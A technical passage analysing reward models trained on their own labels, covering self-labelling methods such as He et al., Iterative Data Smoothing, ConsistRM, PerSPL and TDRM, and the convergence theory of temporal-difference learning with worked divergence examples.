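When the model labels unlabelled pairs, the accuracy of the labels kept by a confidence threshold depends on how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. If its probabilities are accurate, at most one in five of the labels kept at a threshold of 0.8 is wrong. But if the model has learned to favour long answers, its most confident labels will include many that wrongly favour the longer answer, and raising the threshold may even increase their share.

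### How a hard label affects other pairs

Hard self-labels with a small α can raise the model's accuracy only because real pairs share features. If pairs had no features in common, these labels would never change which response the model scores higher.

This example uses the linear loop with squared error again. Two features, each recorded as +1 or −1, describe which response in a comparison is more correct and which is longer. In the human-labelled comparisons, the two responses have equal length and people always choose the more correct one. In the unlabelled comparisons, the more correct response is also the longer one 90% of the time. The labelled variation in correctness is 1, the unlabelled variation in each feature is 9, and λ = 1.

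Fitting the human labels alone gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0, and soft self-labels leave both weights unchanged. Hard self-labels always mark the more correct response as preferred, with full certainty. The next fit gives correctness a weight of 0.83 and length a weight of 0.12, because the ridge penalty is smaller when the prediction is spread over two correlated features. These weights produce the same hard labels, so further rounds don't change them.

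The model now rewards length, although no human label supported that. If the second feature had been sound reasoning instead, the same step would have taught the model something useful. Training on hard labels can teach the model to reward any feature that accompanies its confident judgments, whether good or bad.

He et al. (2024) trained a reward model on its own hard labels, using a confidence threshold of 0.8. In every round, they relabelled the whole unlabelled pool, added the labels that met the threshold to the original human-labelled set, and continued training from the current weights. A wrong self-label could therefore drop out in a later round, though its effect on the weights might remain.

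Their best results came from Llama3-8B, which started with one sixteenth of the original labels. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 68.8% before self-labelling and 79.0%, 82.8% and 84.2% after the three rounds. Training on all the labels gave 86.2%, so self-labelling closed almost nine tenths of the gap. Each gain after the first was about 0.37 times the previous one, as would happen in a loop approaching a fixed point. If that pattern continued, accuracy would level off at about 85%. However, three gains from one run are weak evidence for a rate, and the smaller Gemma-2B model did not follow the pattern. Its largest gain came in the second round, just before it levelled off.

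The Gemma experiment also shows how the human share can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. As the model grew more confident, more of its labels passed the threshold. Self-labels made up 43.5% of the training set in the first round and about 57% in the next two. If every example counts equally, the human share α fell from about 0.57 to 0.43.

Before self-labelling, Gemma was underconfident. Most of its predictions on the remaining data were close to 0.5, and it was right more often than they implied. After three rounds, its confidence had risen and its probabilities matched the actual outcomes more closely. This improvement may not carry over to a model that is already well calibrated, because the single-pair calculation predicts that hard labels raise confidence whether or not the model was underconfident.

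He and colleagues also ran the loop on PairRM, a small existing reward model, without any labelled data. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because accuracy on the safety comparisons jumped from 39.8% to 88.9%. The higher average hid a fall from 53.3% to 43.0% on the harder chat comparisons, called Chat Hard. He and colleagues blamed Gemma's low Chat Hard score on a conflict over answer length, which could also explain this fall. That explanation would fit the two-feature example, but they did not train PairRM on true labels for the same data, so the results can't separate the effect of the self-labels from that of the new responses.

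### Relabelling gradually

The loops described so far label new data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) instead revises the human labels themselves, to stop reward models from overfitting to rare comparisons. In its example, people compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but responses 1 and 3 only once. Ordinary training can lower the loss on that single comparison indefinitely by widening the score gap in the winner's favor, so it treats one noisy judgment as a certainty.

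Their method starts with the human labels. After each pass through the data, called an epoch, it replaces every label with

(1 − β) × old label + β × model's current probability

where β controls how fast the labels change. This is the overwriting scheme in which the human signal fades, since the method keeps no separate copy of the original labels. Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.7 for their language-model experiments. An original label therefore has a weight of 1 in the first epoch, 0.3 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

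For one pair of responses and small steps, it is possible to work out where this ends. Let m be the speed at which training changes the score gap, which grows with the number of comparisons of that pair. The gap moves by m times the difference between the average label and the prediction. The average label moves the opposite way, by β times the same difference. As a result, gap / m + average label / β stays constant throughout. If the gap starts at zero, the process stops when

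model's probability for A + (β/m) × score gap = share of comparisons that A won

This is also the condition for fitting the pair by logistic regression with a ridge penalty proportional to β/m. If A won 73% of a pair's thousand comparisons and β/m is 0.001, the model's probability that A wins ends at 0.73. If A won a pair's only comparison, β/m is 1 and the probability ends at 0.60 instead of approaching 1. Gradual relabelling thus penalises rarely compared pairs more strongly, as Zhu and colleagues intended.

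The paper's theorem gives a less favourable long-run result, where the only resting point has equal rewards for all responses. The paper relies on the model learning common pairs much faster than their labels change, so that it is accurate long before it collapses. The less favourable result comes from a simplification in the equations, which use a single number for all the labels on a pair and so move the labels on comparisons that A lost in the wrong direction. When each comparison has its own label, as in the paper's algorithm, any set of scores is a resting point once the labels agree with it. The loop can therefore stop at a useful model, but the data will not correct any later drift.

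Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters, using a larger reward model to stand in for human judgment. Models trained the ordinary way began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss of the smoothed models fell until it levelled off. At the end of each epoch, they also restored the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. Some of the stability may come from restoring these checkpoints.

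### Changing the filter during the run

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) started with 15% of the labels and changed the confidence rule during training. The model gives each response a probability of being good. The first rule keeps a pair if one response is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs qualify, a second rule keeps any pair whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.3. The loop stops when the second rule also finds too few pairs.

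Huang and colleagues describe the second rule as a move to harder comparisons, such as those between two good answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, it requires the model to prefer one answer with a probability of at least 0.78, while the first rule admits pairs with a probability as low as 0.60. The second rule can therefore admit two good answers only if the model already separates them clearly.

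Self-labelling raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points across three models and four datasets. Llama3-8B's accuracy on a dataset of helpfulness comparisons rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on all the labels. On UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4 rather than people, its accuracy reached 74.5%, slightly higher than with all the labels. Most of the improvement came early. The second round helped least and lowered the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback.

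Huang and colleagues state a theorem that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. It assumes that the first model is right more than half the time and that its confident labels are too. They argue only in words that training on such labels improves the model, and the assumptions don't support this crucial step. A model could be right on 70% of all pairs but only 60% of those it labels confidently, and the labels would then be less accurate than the model trained on them. Accuracy fell in their own second round, contrary to the theorem, and they acknowledge that the method still needs a rigorous analysis. The single-pair calculation supports filtering out low-confidence labels, but it gives no reason to expect improvement in every round.

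### Adding remembered votes

*ConsistRM*, from April 2026, trains a reward model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. The model produces eight verdicts for each comparison, each counted as +1 or −1. The method averages them, adds the average of all the labels it has stored for that comparison, and uses the sign of the sum as the new label. If the sum is zero, the comparison gets no label and no reward. Otherwise, training rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for matching verdicts whose critiques resemble the others.

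The memory makes labels hard to reverse. Suppose every stored label for a comparison favours A, so that their average is 1. If seven of the eight new verdicts favour B, the average of the new verdicts is −0.75. The two averages sum to +0.25, so the label still favours A. The method then stores another label for A, so the same vote would fail again next time. Even a unanimous vote for B produces only a tie, after which a later vote can change the label.

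Memory protects a label from a bad batch of verdicts, whether the label is right or wrong. The loop gives no weight to human labels, so nothing in the single-pair analysis corrects a wrong verdict once it has settled. The analysis does support using memory against noise, and the experiments agree. With Qwen3-8B, training with both stored labels and current votes raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Without the stored labels, the trained model scored 70.4%, slightly less than before training. Keeping the stored labels but dropping the current votes lowered accuracy much less, to 72.3%.

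The full method also did better than the same kind of training on human labels (72.5%) and than rewarding agreement with the current majority (71.7%). The accuracy of the self-labels rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. When the developers removed the self-labels that disagreed with the human ones and trained again, the average barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the remaining errors do not seem to have hurt the model's performance.

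The training relied on people more than these figures suggest. The developers started with human-labelled comparisons and removed those where all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. They therefore used the human labels to select the training examples, though never as labels to train on. Someone starting with unlabelled data could not repeat this filtering.

### Calibrating against human labels

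*PerSPL*, from October 2026, labels individual responses instead of pairs. Predicting whether a particular user would like a response without seeing an alternative requires scores that mean the same thing on different prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. Suppose a user's preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. Both rankings are right, but the rejected response on the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred one on the second, so any common threshold would mislabel at least one of them.

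The method therefore adds a small penalty on the square of the average score in each human-labelled pair, which pulls both pairs towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a separate curve for each user, using only that user's human-labelled comparisons, to convert a score into the probability that the user prefers the response. Responses with a high enough probability get the label 1, those with a low enough probability get 0, and the rest stay unlabelled.

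Hard labels inflate the model's scores, so a fixed score threshold would admit more and more labels. Refitting the curve to human choices counters this by converting the inflated scores back into the frequencies observed in those choices. The correction is incomplete because the curve is fitted to the same comparisons that trained the model, and a model usually separates its training examples more cleanly than new ones. Restarting from random weights in each round prevents errors in the old weights from carrying over directly, but a wrong self-label can still pass them on.

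The centring penalty has the clearest experimental support. The linear analysis also fits this case best, since *PerSPL* trains a small linear scoring layer on a frozen reward model. The penalty controls the overall score level, which comparisons do not. In four experimental settings, adding self-labels without the penalty lowered accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 points, while adding them with the penalty raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty alone changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. For users added after training, self-labels improved accuracy by only 0 to 0.6 points, and in three of the four settings the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

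The confidence threshold had surprisingly little effect. Varying it from 0.5, which keeps practically every label, to 0.9 changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points on one benchmark. He et al. had warned that training on all the self-labels would leave a model no better than it started. But in *PerSPL*, which uses calibration and weights human labels heavily, keeping all the self-labels lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points compared with the chosen threshold.

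Changing α between 0.4 and 0.9 also made little difference, at most 0.23 points. The main experiments used values from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the sharpening condition, an α of 0.7 guarantees a contraction for any s up to 3.3 if the human labels and self-labels cover the same inputs. The tests did not check the single-pair analysis at small values of α, where it predicts the most trouble.

The choice of unlabelled responses had a larger effect. One test used simulated users and reversed 20% of their preference labels. Self-labelling added 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from two other models.

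## When labels come from the model's score of a later step

A reward model that labels an early step of a solution with its own score for a later step, as *TDRM* does, loses the guarantee that kept the linear loop from diverging. In 1996, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example that diverges with only two states, one weight and no rewards.

### Two steps that share one weight

Suppose every solution consists of one early step followed by some late steps. The scoring layer's only input is a feature that equals 1 at the early step and 2 at every late step. With weight w, the model scores the early step w and each late step 2w. Every solution fails, so the correct score is 0 at every step, which the model produces when w = 0. In each round, the developer labels every step with γ times the model's current score for the next step, then refits w by least squares.

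If the training set contains only early steps, each label is γ × 2w. The feature is 1, so the new weight equals the label:

next w = 2γ × current w

With γ = 0.95, each unit added to w adds 1.9 units to the next label, so fitting the early step multiplies w by 1.9 each round. After ten rounds, w is more than 600 times its original size. The loop diverges for any γ above one half.

Late steps pull the other way. After each late step the solution ends with a probability written here as ε, and otherwise it continues with another late step. The average label for a late step is γ(1 − ε) × 2w, which is a little below its current score. If early and late steps count equally in the fit,

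next w = γ(6 − 4ε)/5 × current w

At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the factor is 1.10, so an error grows about 130-fold in 50 rounds. In the original version, the late step repeats forever, so ε is 0, the factor is 6γ/5, and the loop diverges for any γ above 5/6.

The policy itself visits late steps far more often. With ε = 0.05, an average solution has one early step and 20 late ones. Fitting them in that proportion gives

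next w = γ(4 − 2ε)/(4 + ε) × current w

The factor is now 0.91, and the weight converges to zero. With these values of γ and ε, the loop converges whenever the training set has more than about 2.3 late steps for each early one.

Each part of the example has a counterpart in a reward model:

| In the example | In a reward model that scores partial solutions |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the steps written so far |
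| Feature, 1 or 2 | A property that grows as a solution proceeds, such as the amount of worked algebra |
| Weight w | One weight in the scoring layer |
| Transition | The policy writes one more step |
| Reward | The checked outcome at the end of the solution |
| Discount γ | The factor that multiplies the next step's score to make a label |
| Probability ε | The chance that the solution ends after the current late step |
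| State frequencies | The mix of early and late steps in the training set |

A developer could produce the diverging mix through choices that look sensible. The scoring layer receives the same input for every late step in the example, so removing near-duplicates would leave one late step for each early one. Balancing the dataset by position would do the same. A confidence threshold also changes the mix if it discards more late steps than early ones.

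### Why the policy's own frequencies give convergence

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) that temporal-difference learning with a linear model converges if training visits the states as often as the process itself does. The proof depends on measuring the distance between two sets of scores as the square root of a weighted sum of their squared differences, where each state's weight is how often the process visits it.

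Each round begins by replacing every state's score with the average score of the states that may follow it. This cannot increase the distance. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the new squared difference at a state is at most the average squared difference over its successors. Over a long run, successors occur with the same frequencies as states, because every state visited is the successor of the one before. Averaging this bound over the states visited therefore gives the original squared distance.

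The round then multiplies the scores by γ and adds the rewards. The rewards are the same for both sets of scores, so they cancel in the difference, and the distance shrinks by the factor γ.

Finally, the round refits the model to these labels by weighted least squares, which finds the closest scores that the model can represent. This is called a projection. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared size of the labels equals the squared size of the fit plus the squared size of the fitting error, so the fit is never larger than the labels. Because the model is linear, the same holds for the difference between two sets of labels, so refitting cannot increase the distance either.

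Together these operations form a contraction with a rate of at most γ, so by Banach's theorem they have exactly one fixed point. The table shows how the distance between the current weight and the correct weight of zero changes over one round of the two-step example. Each column uses its own training frequencies to measure distance, and the factors are cumulative.

| After this operation | Frequencies as visited | Early and late steps equal | Early steps only |
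|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the next step's score | 0.97 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| Multiplying by γ = 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.90 |
| Refitting | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights slightly after each transition instead of refitting them fully. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that the average adjustment moves the weights towards the same fixed point. The weights converge with probability 1 if the learning rate shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. A rate of 1/n at the nth step satisfies both conditions.

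The fixed point may not be the best fit to the true scores. In the earlier bound on the final error, δ/(1 − q), δ is here the error of the best linear fit, because labels computed from the true scores equal those scores and only the refit changes them. With q = γ = 0.95, the bound is 20 times that error, the same factor as in the 1997 theorem for one-step labels.

A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a much better factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error of the fixed point is the squared error of the best fit plus the squared distance between the two. That distance is at most γ times the error of the fixed point, because one exact round takes the true scores to the best fit and leaves the fixed point where it is. Solving for the error gives at most

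(error of the best fit) / √(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.95 the factor is 3.2. Taking labels from several steps ahead lowers it further. If some setting of the weights matches the true scores exactly, the error is zero for any γ. However, the bound applies to the average error, weighted by how often the policy visits each step, so the scores of rarely visited steps can be much less accurate.

### When training frequencies differ from the policy's

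With other training frequencies, the refit is still a projection and γ still shrinks the distance. The proof fails at the transition because successors no longer occur with the frequencies used in the fit. In the equal mix, late steps supply all the labels but make up only half of the training set, so a disagreement about late steps gets more weight after the transition than before it. Measuring distance with the policy's frequencies fixes the proof at the transition, but the refit can then increase the distance because it still uses the training frequencies as weights.

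Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any frequencies fixed in advance, temporal-difference learning diverges for some process with zero rewards and some feature. Some mismatches are still safe, and a simple sufficient condition uses the ratio of each step's share of the training set to its share of the policy's visits. If the largest ratio is less than 1/γ² times the smallest, full refitting is still a contraction, because the change of weights can stretch the transition by at most the square root of the largest ratio divided by the smallest.

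The condition allows a spread of only 11% at γ = 0.95 and a factor of four at γ = 0.5. The real limit can be much looser. In the two-step example, the number of late steps per early step can fall from 20 to 2.3, a factor of nearly nine, without causing instability.

For a reward model, the easiest way to satisfy the theorem's conditions is to train on whole solutions. The developer labels every step of each recorded solution with the model's score for the next step in the same solution. Each step then supplies at most one label and is also a training example. The sum of squared differences over the successors therefore cannot exceed the sum over all steps, as the proof requires. The result holds for the finite dataset, even if it is small or unrepresentative. It also holds if every solution has the same total weight in the loss, since neighbouring steps within a solution still have equal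 weights.

If the solutions come from a different policy, the loop still converges, but the scores estimate that policy's chances of success. The loop may no longer converge if a developer wants scores for the current policy and changes the labels without changing the mix of training steps. For example, the developer might have the current policy write a new continuation of an old partial solution and use the score of that continuation as the label. If the continuation never becomes a training example, nothing corrects its score directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the standard term off-policy for methods that learn about one policy from data that another produced.

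### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

The two-step model has fewer weights than states, but models with more weights than states can diverge too. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives an example, which in its usual form has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. Each of the six upper states has its own weight, and its score is twice that weight plus a shared weight. The seventh state's score is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the training data include all seven states equally often.

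Suppose the seventh score is positive and higher than the rest, and γ is close to 1. All six upper states then have labels above their scores, so training on each of them raises the shared weight. Each unit added to the shared weight raises the upper scores by 1 but the seventh score by 2, so the labels rise as well. Training on the seventh state lowers the shared weight, but only weakly, because with γ = 0.99 its label is only 1% below its score.

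The weights grow without bound however small the learning rate is, even though setting them all to zero would give exactly the right scores. If training sampled states as often as the policy visits them, it would soon sample only the seventh state, and the scores there would converge. Researchers have used the example ever since to test new algorithms. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, reports that gradient-based versions of temporal-difference learning removed the divergence but converge slowly on this example.

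Reinforcement learning researchers call the combination behind these examples the deadly triad: bootstrapping, off-policy data, and function approximation, which means a model that shares weights between states instead of storing a separate score for each. The two-step example shows the effect of removing each part:

- Without bootstrapping, the label for every step is the actual outcome, 0, and the first fit gives the right answer.
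- Without off-policy data, the factor falls from 1.10 to 0.91.
- Without shared weights, the late score falls by about 10% per round under its own labels, and the early score follows it down.

The three parts also vary in degree. Hanna, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in a 2025 lecture that larger networks generalise less indiscriminately between states, that labels which look further ahead rely less on bootstrapping, and that a developer can control how far the sampled data depart from the policy. A reward model can therefore have all three parts and still be stable, so their presence is a reason to measure the growth rate.

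### Models that only average their labels

Some models are stable no matter how often each step appears in training. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved convergence for a class of models called averagers. An averager's scores are weighted averages of the training labels, with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The class includes k-nearest-neighbour methods, which would score a partial solution by averaging the labels of the k most similar training steps.

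The proof defines the distance between two sets of scores as their largest difference at any state. If no label changes by more than 0.1, no average of the labels can change by more than 0.1, so refitting does not increase this distance. Averaging over next states does not increase it either, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Each round is therefore a contraction with a rate of at most γ. The proof does not use the frequencies of the states.

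Least squares on a shared feature lacks this property. When the two-step model fits an early label of 1.9w, its score for a late step becomes 3.8w, which is outside the range of the labels. If the model gave early and late steps one common score, the factor would be 0.95 for training on early steps alone and 0.93 for the equal mix.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that a table giving each group of states one shared score converges no matter which states in the group are sampled during training, but the resulting scores can be inaccurate. If the true scores within each group differ by at most some amount, the final error is at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, this bound is 20 times the variation within a group. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this margin distressing, but expected real problems to come close to it only rarely.

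An averager also cannot score a new solution higher than the highest label in its training data. A reward model with an ordinary linear scoring layer isn't an averager, so Gordon's guarantee applies only if the developer replaces that layer, for example with a nearest-neighbour rule on the network's features.

### One equation and several ways to solve it

The on-policy theorem and Gordon's result give sufficient conditions for convergence. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for linear models, whatever the training frequencies.

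Let C be the covariance of the training steps, weighted by how often each step appears. Let K be the matrix that pairs each step's features with those of the next step, and let b contain the products of the features with the rewards. A fixed point must satisfy

(C − γK) × weights = b

A developer who refits completely in every round computes

next weights = C⁻¹(b + γK × current weights)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this fitted iteration. The earlier loop had the same covariance U inside the inverse and in front of the weights. This loop has C inside the inverse and γK in front of the weights, so C is not guaranteed to outweigh γK. In the two-step example, C and K are single numbers, and the growth factor is γK/C.

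Temporal-difference learning takes one small step towards the labels before recomputing them. With a learning rate η, its average update is

next weights = current weights + η × (b − (C − γK) × current weights)

Between temporal-difference learning and a full refit, a developer can take t gradient steps towards one set of labels before relabelling, which is how training with a frozen copy works. Wu and colleagues showed that all three methods solve the same equation but multiply the remaining gap by different matrices, called preconditioners. The preconditioner is η times the identity for temporal-difference learning and C⁻¹ for a full refit. Researchers had usually treated the methods as differing only in how far they move towards each set of labels.

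When the equation has exactly one solution, convergence from every starting point requires the following:

| Method | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Full refit | Every eigenvalue of γC⁻¹K is below 1 in absolute value |
| One gradient step per relabelling | Every eigenvalue of C − γK has a positive real part, and η is small enough |
| t gradient steps per relabelling | Every eigenvalue of I − M(C − γK) is below 1 in absolute value, with M = η × (I + (I − ηC) + … + (I − ηC)ᵗ⁻¹) |

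For one gradient step, the learning rate is small enough exactly when it is below 2 Re(λ)/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ of C − γK. Wu and colleagues thus proved the familiar rule of thumb that a smaller learning rate may work where a larger one fails. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, no learning rate works.

These eigenvalues describe how the error behaves in the long run. The matrices are generally not symmetric, so an error can grow for several rounds before it shrinks, even in a loop that converges. Growth over a few rounds is therefore weak evidence of divergence.

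### Why one method can converge where another diverges

A full refit can be less stable than a gradient step, as a variation on the two-step example shows. Suppose the feature is a solution's length relative to the average, recorded as −1 at the early step and 2 at the late step, and the developer trains only on early steps. Then C = 1 and K = −2. At γ = 0.95, each full refit multiplies the weight by −1.9, so the weight changes sign every round and diverges. If the developer adds one late step for every ten early ones, the factor is −1.10 and the weight still diverges.

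A single gradient step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2.9η instead. This converges for any learning rate below 0.69, and with η = 0.1 the factor is 0.71. More gradient steps per relabelling bring the update closer to a full refit:

| Gradient steps per relabelling (η = 0.1) | Factor per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | −0.19 |
| 11 | −0.99 |
| 12 | −1.08 |
| Full refit | −1.90 |

Five steps per relabelling converge much faster than one, but twelve diverge. Lowering the learning rate to 0.09 makes twelve steps converge, but slowly. Wu and colleagues proved more generally that if temporal-difference learning converges at some learning rate, then any finite number of steps per relabelling also converges at a small enough rate. The safe rate may shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows, which is how a full refit can diverge.

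In Baird's counterexample, single gradient steps diverge at every learning rate, but repeated full refits converge. The eight weights can match any labels on the seven states exactly, so each refit sets every score to γ times the old seventh score. With γ = 0.99, the scores then shrink by 1% per round, as they would if a table stored each state's score separately.

When the equation has exactly one solution, a full refit converges if and only if, at every learning rate below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C, partial refits also converge for all sufficiently large numbers of gradient steps. This equivalence covers only large numbers of steps, so it doesn't determine whether temporal-difference learning converges.

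In the original two-step example with the equal mix, none of these methods helps. C − γK is negative, so the factor is above 1 for any number of gradient steps and any learning rate small enough for ordinary regression to converge. The developer has to change the data, the labels or the model.

Reward models often have thousands of features, many of them redundant, and the equation may then have several solutions or none. Wu and colleagues found that a solution exists for every possible reward if and only if 1 is not an eigenvalue of γC⁻¹K, with a generalised inverse in place of C⁻¹ when features are redundant. Under this mild condition, a full refit also has a single fixed point, which partly explains why full refits have a reputation for stability. In directions that the data do not determine, temporal-difference learning can retain part of its starting weights, and repeated training errors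 can cause drift.

Redundant features also change the effect of taking more gradient steps per relabelling. The extra steps are likely to make an unstable loop worse unless the model has enough features to fit every step's label independently. Wu and colleagues proved that, with on-policy data, some learning rate makes the average temporal-difference update converge even when features are redundant, a case the 1997 theorem excluded for simplicity.

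### What changes in a reward model

The theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concerns a process that never ends and a γ below 1. A solution has a last step, however, and the outcome of a mathematics problem or a program is often known. When it is, it gives the last step an external label, and in a table with a separate score for each step, that label determines all the earlier scores. The last score is right after one round, the one before it after two, and all the scores in a ten-step solution after ten, even with γ = 1.

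Shared weights remove this guarantee, but training on whole solutions restores convergence. With one feature and γ = 1, the growth factor is the sum of the products of neighbouring steps' features divided by the sum of the squares. For solutions with at most H scored steps, that ratio cannot exceed

cos(π / (H + 1))

The same number limits the long-run rate for any number of features, and if γ is below 1, the limit is multiplied by γ. Without discounting, the limit is 0.96 for ten steps and 0.998 for fifty, so a loop on long solutions may need several hundred rounds to halve an error. If γ is 1 and the training set contains only early steps, the fit never uses the known outcomes, and the weight in the two-step model doubles every round.

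Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* covers the undiscounted case for averagers. If every policy is certain to reach an end state, the update is still a contraction when distance is measured with suitable weights on the states. The averager must then not increase this weighted distance, which is a stricter requirement than averaging alone.

Known outcomes can help at earlier steps too. Suppose the label for each step combines the final outcome, with weight α, and the model's score for the next step, with weight 1 − α. This multiplies every eigenvalue of the refit by 1 − α. The equal mix, which has a factor of 1.10, then converges for any α above about 0.09. Training on early steps alone, which has a factor of 1.9, requires an α above 0.47. External labels therefore stabilise this loop, as they did the loop with sharpened labels, and a larger growth factor requires giving them more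 weight.

Many reward models restrict their scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for a probability of success. This prevents the scores from growing without bound, but they can still settle at wrong values. Suppose the developer limits the scores in the equal mix to between −1 and 1 before using them as labels. A weight that starts at 0.01 grows by 10% per round for about 40 rounds and then settles at 0.55. The model then gives every late step the highest possible score, although all the solutions fail. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2023) combined bounded values with a frozen copy to obtain a stable version of Q-learning, a related method for finding the best policy.

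Neural networks depart furthest from the theory. Refitting is safe in the on-policy proof because the scores that a linear model can represent form a flat space, but the scores that a neural network can represent form a curved set. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the property that makes refitting safe in terms of flat spaces, and warns that a curved set may not even have a unique point closest to a given target.

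Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example in which temporal-difference learning diverges even with on-policy data. The example has three states with zero rewards, and a single parameter determines all three scores. As the parameter grows, the scores trace a widening spiral around zero. The exact update shrinks the scores but also rotates them, and the nearest point on the spiral is then further from zero than the starting point. Temporal-difference learning therefore moves the scores outwards along the spiral without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave this way.

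A large network can fit nearly every training label, but it acts like a table only on the steps it trains on. The two-step model fits its early labels perfectly when it trains on early steps alone, yet it still diverges because those labels come from a step outside the training set. Baird's example shows that even complete coverage doesn't guarantee stability when training uses gradient steps instead of full refits. Wu and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning is stable, however often each state is trained on, if the feature vectors of different states are orthogonal, meaning that training on one state leaves the scores of all others unchanged. Neighbouring steps of a solution share most of their text, so their features are unlikely to be close to orthogonal.

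When a linear scoring layer on a frozen language model is trained with squared error, C and K are sums over the training set, so the developer can check the exact conditions before the first round. If the network's features also change during training, the same calculation describes only small movements around the current weights.

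## A step-by-step reward model trained by temporal differences

*TDRM* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) trains a step-level reward model on whole recorded solutions and takes each label from the same solution as the step it labels. This meets the main condition of the on-policy convergence theorem. The theorem covers only linear models, but training this way avoids the mismatch that makes the two-step example diverge.

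### How the labels are computed

For every step t except the last, the label starts as

target = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ × r(t+n−1) + γⁿ × (current score of step t+n)

Each r is the reward for a single step, and n is the number of steps to look ahead, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1, 2 or 3. If the solution ends within n steps, the target omits the model's score. The last step's label is the known outcome. A clamp then limits the target to the range from 0 to 1. The result is a soft label in the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when the model's probability equals the label.

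The known outcome keeps the scores from being arbitrary. If no other step earns a reward and γ is 1, a model trained without that outcome could match every label by giving all the steps of a solution the same score. A longer look-ahead passes the outcome back to earlier steps in fewer rounds. For a ten-step solution, a table of separate scores needs four rounds at n = 3, instead of ten at n = 1. For a linear model with shared weights, the limit on the long-run rate falls from 0.96 to 0.81, which cuts the time to halve an error from about 17 rounds to about 3.

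Zhang and colleagues' model received more outside supervision than this. Their training data mark every step as correct or incorrect, and a formula based on length turns these marks into rewards of 1 to 2 for correct steps and −10 to 0 for incorrect ones. At n = 1, the model's own score therefore has almost no effect on the labels. A correct step's target is at least 1 before the model's score is added, so the clamp always sets it to 1. An incorrect step's target can exceed 0 only if its penalty is smaller than 1, which happens over about a fifth of the possible lengths. Under the printed formula, most one-step labels are thus the same hard labels that an ordinary step-level model would use. The two models still behaved differently, so either the remaining labels matter, the code departs from the formula, or chance differences between training runs contributed.

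The clamp prevents runaway labels. While the unclamped target is above 1 or below 0, a small change in the later score does not change the label, so an error cannot grow as it passes back. For the same reason, a wrong label stays in place, so growth ends in saturation, as it did in the two-step example with bounded scores. The weights may keep growing, because a probability reaches exactly 1 only when the model's raw output, called a logit, is infinite. Cross-entropy training on a label of 1 therefore keeps pushing the logit up after the score appears to have settled.

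### What longer look-ahead guarantees

The model's own score has weight γⁿ in an n-step target, which at γ = 0.95 is 0.95 for one step and 0.86 for three. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) proves that a large enough n stabilises a linear model even on off-policy data, if every state appears in training. Refitting multiplies the largest disagreement between two sets of labels by at most a fixed factor c, and looking n steps ahead multiplies it by at most γⁿ, so the update is a contraction once c × γⁿ is below 1.

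One of their examples matches Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original, with both states used equally often in training, except that the second state's feature is 3 instead of 2, which makes c 1.2. At γ = 0.99, each round with one-step labels multiplies the weight by 1.188. With n-step labels, the factor first drops below 1 at n = 19. Lim and Lee's general formula for the gradient version, which is sufficient but not necessary, gives a threshold of 35.

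Few written solutions are much longer than 19 steps. Lim and Lee point out that an episode that ends within n steps needs no bootstrapping, so a look-ahead long enough for the guarantee may amount to training on outcomes alone. The required n also grows as γ approaches 1.

Below the guaranteed value, a longer look-ahead can increase the growth factor. Suppose solutions alternate between calculations, with a feature of 1, and checks, with a feature of 2, and the developer trains only on the calculations. At γ = 0.95, the growth factor is 1.90 for n = 1, 0.90 for n = 2, 1.71 for n = 3 and 0.81 for n = 4. It is higher for odd n because each calculation is then labelled with the score of a check instead of the score of another calculation.

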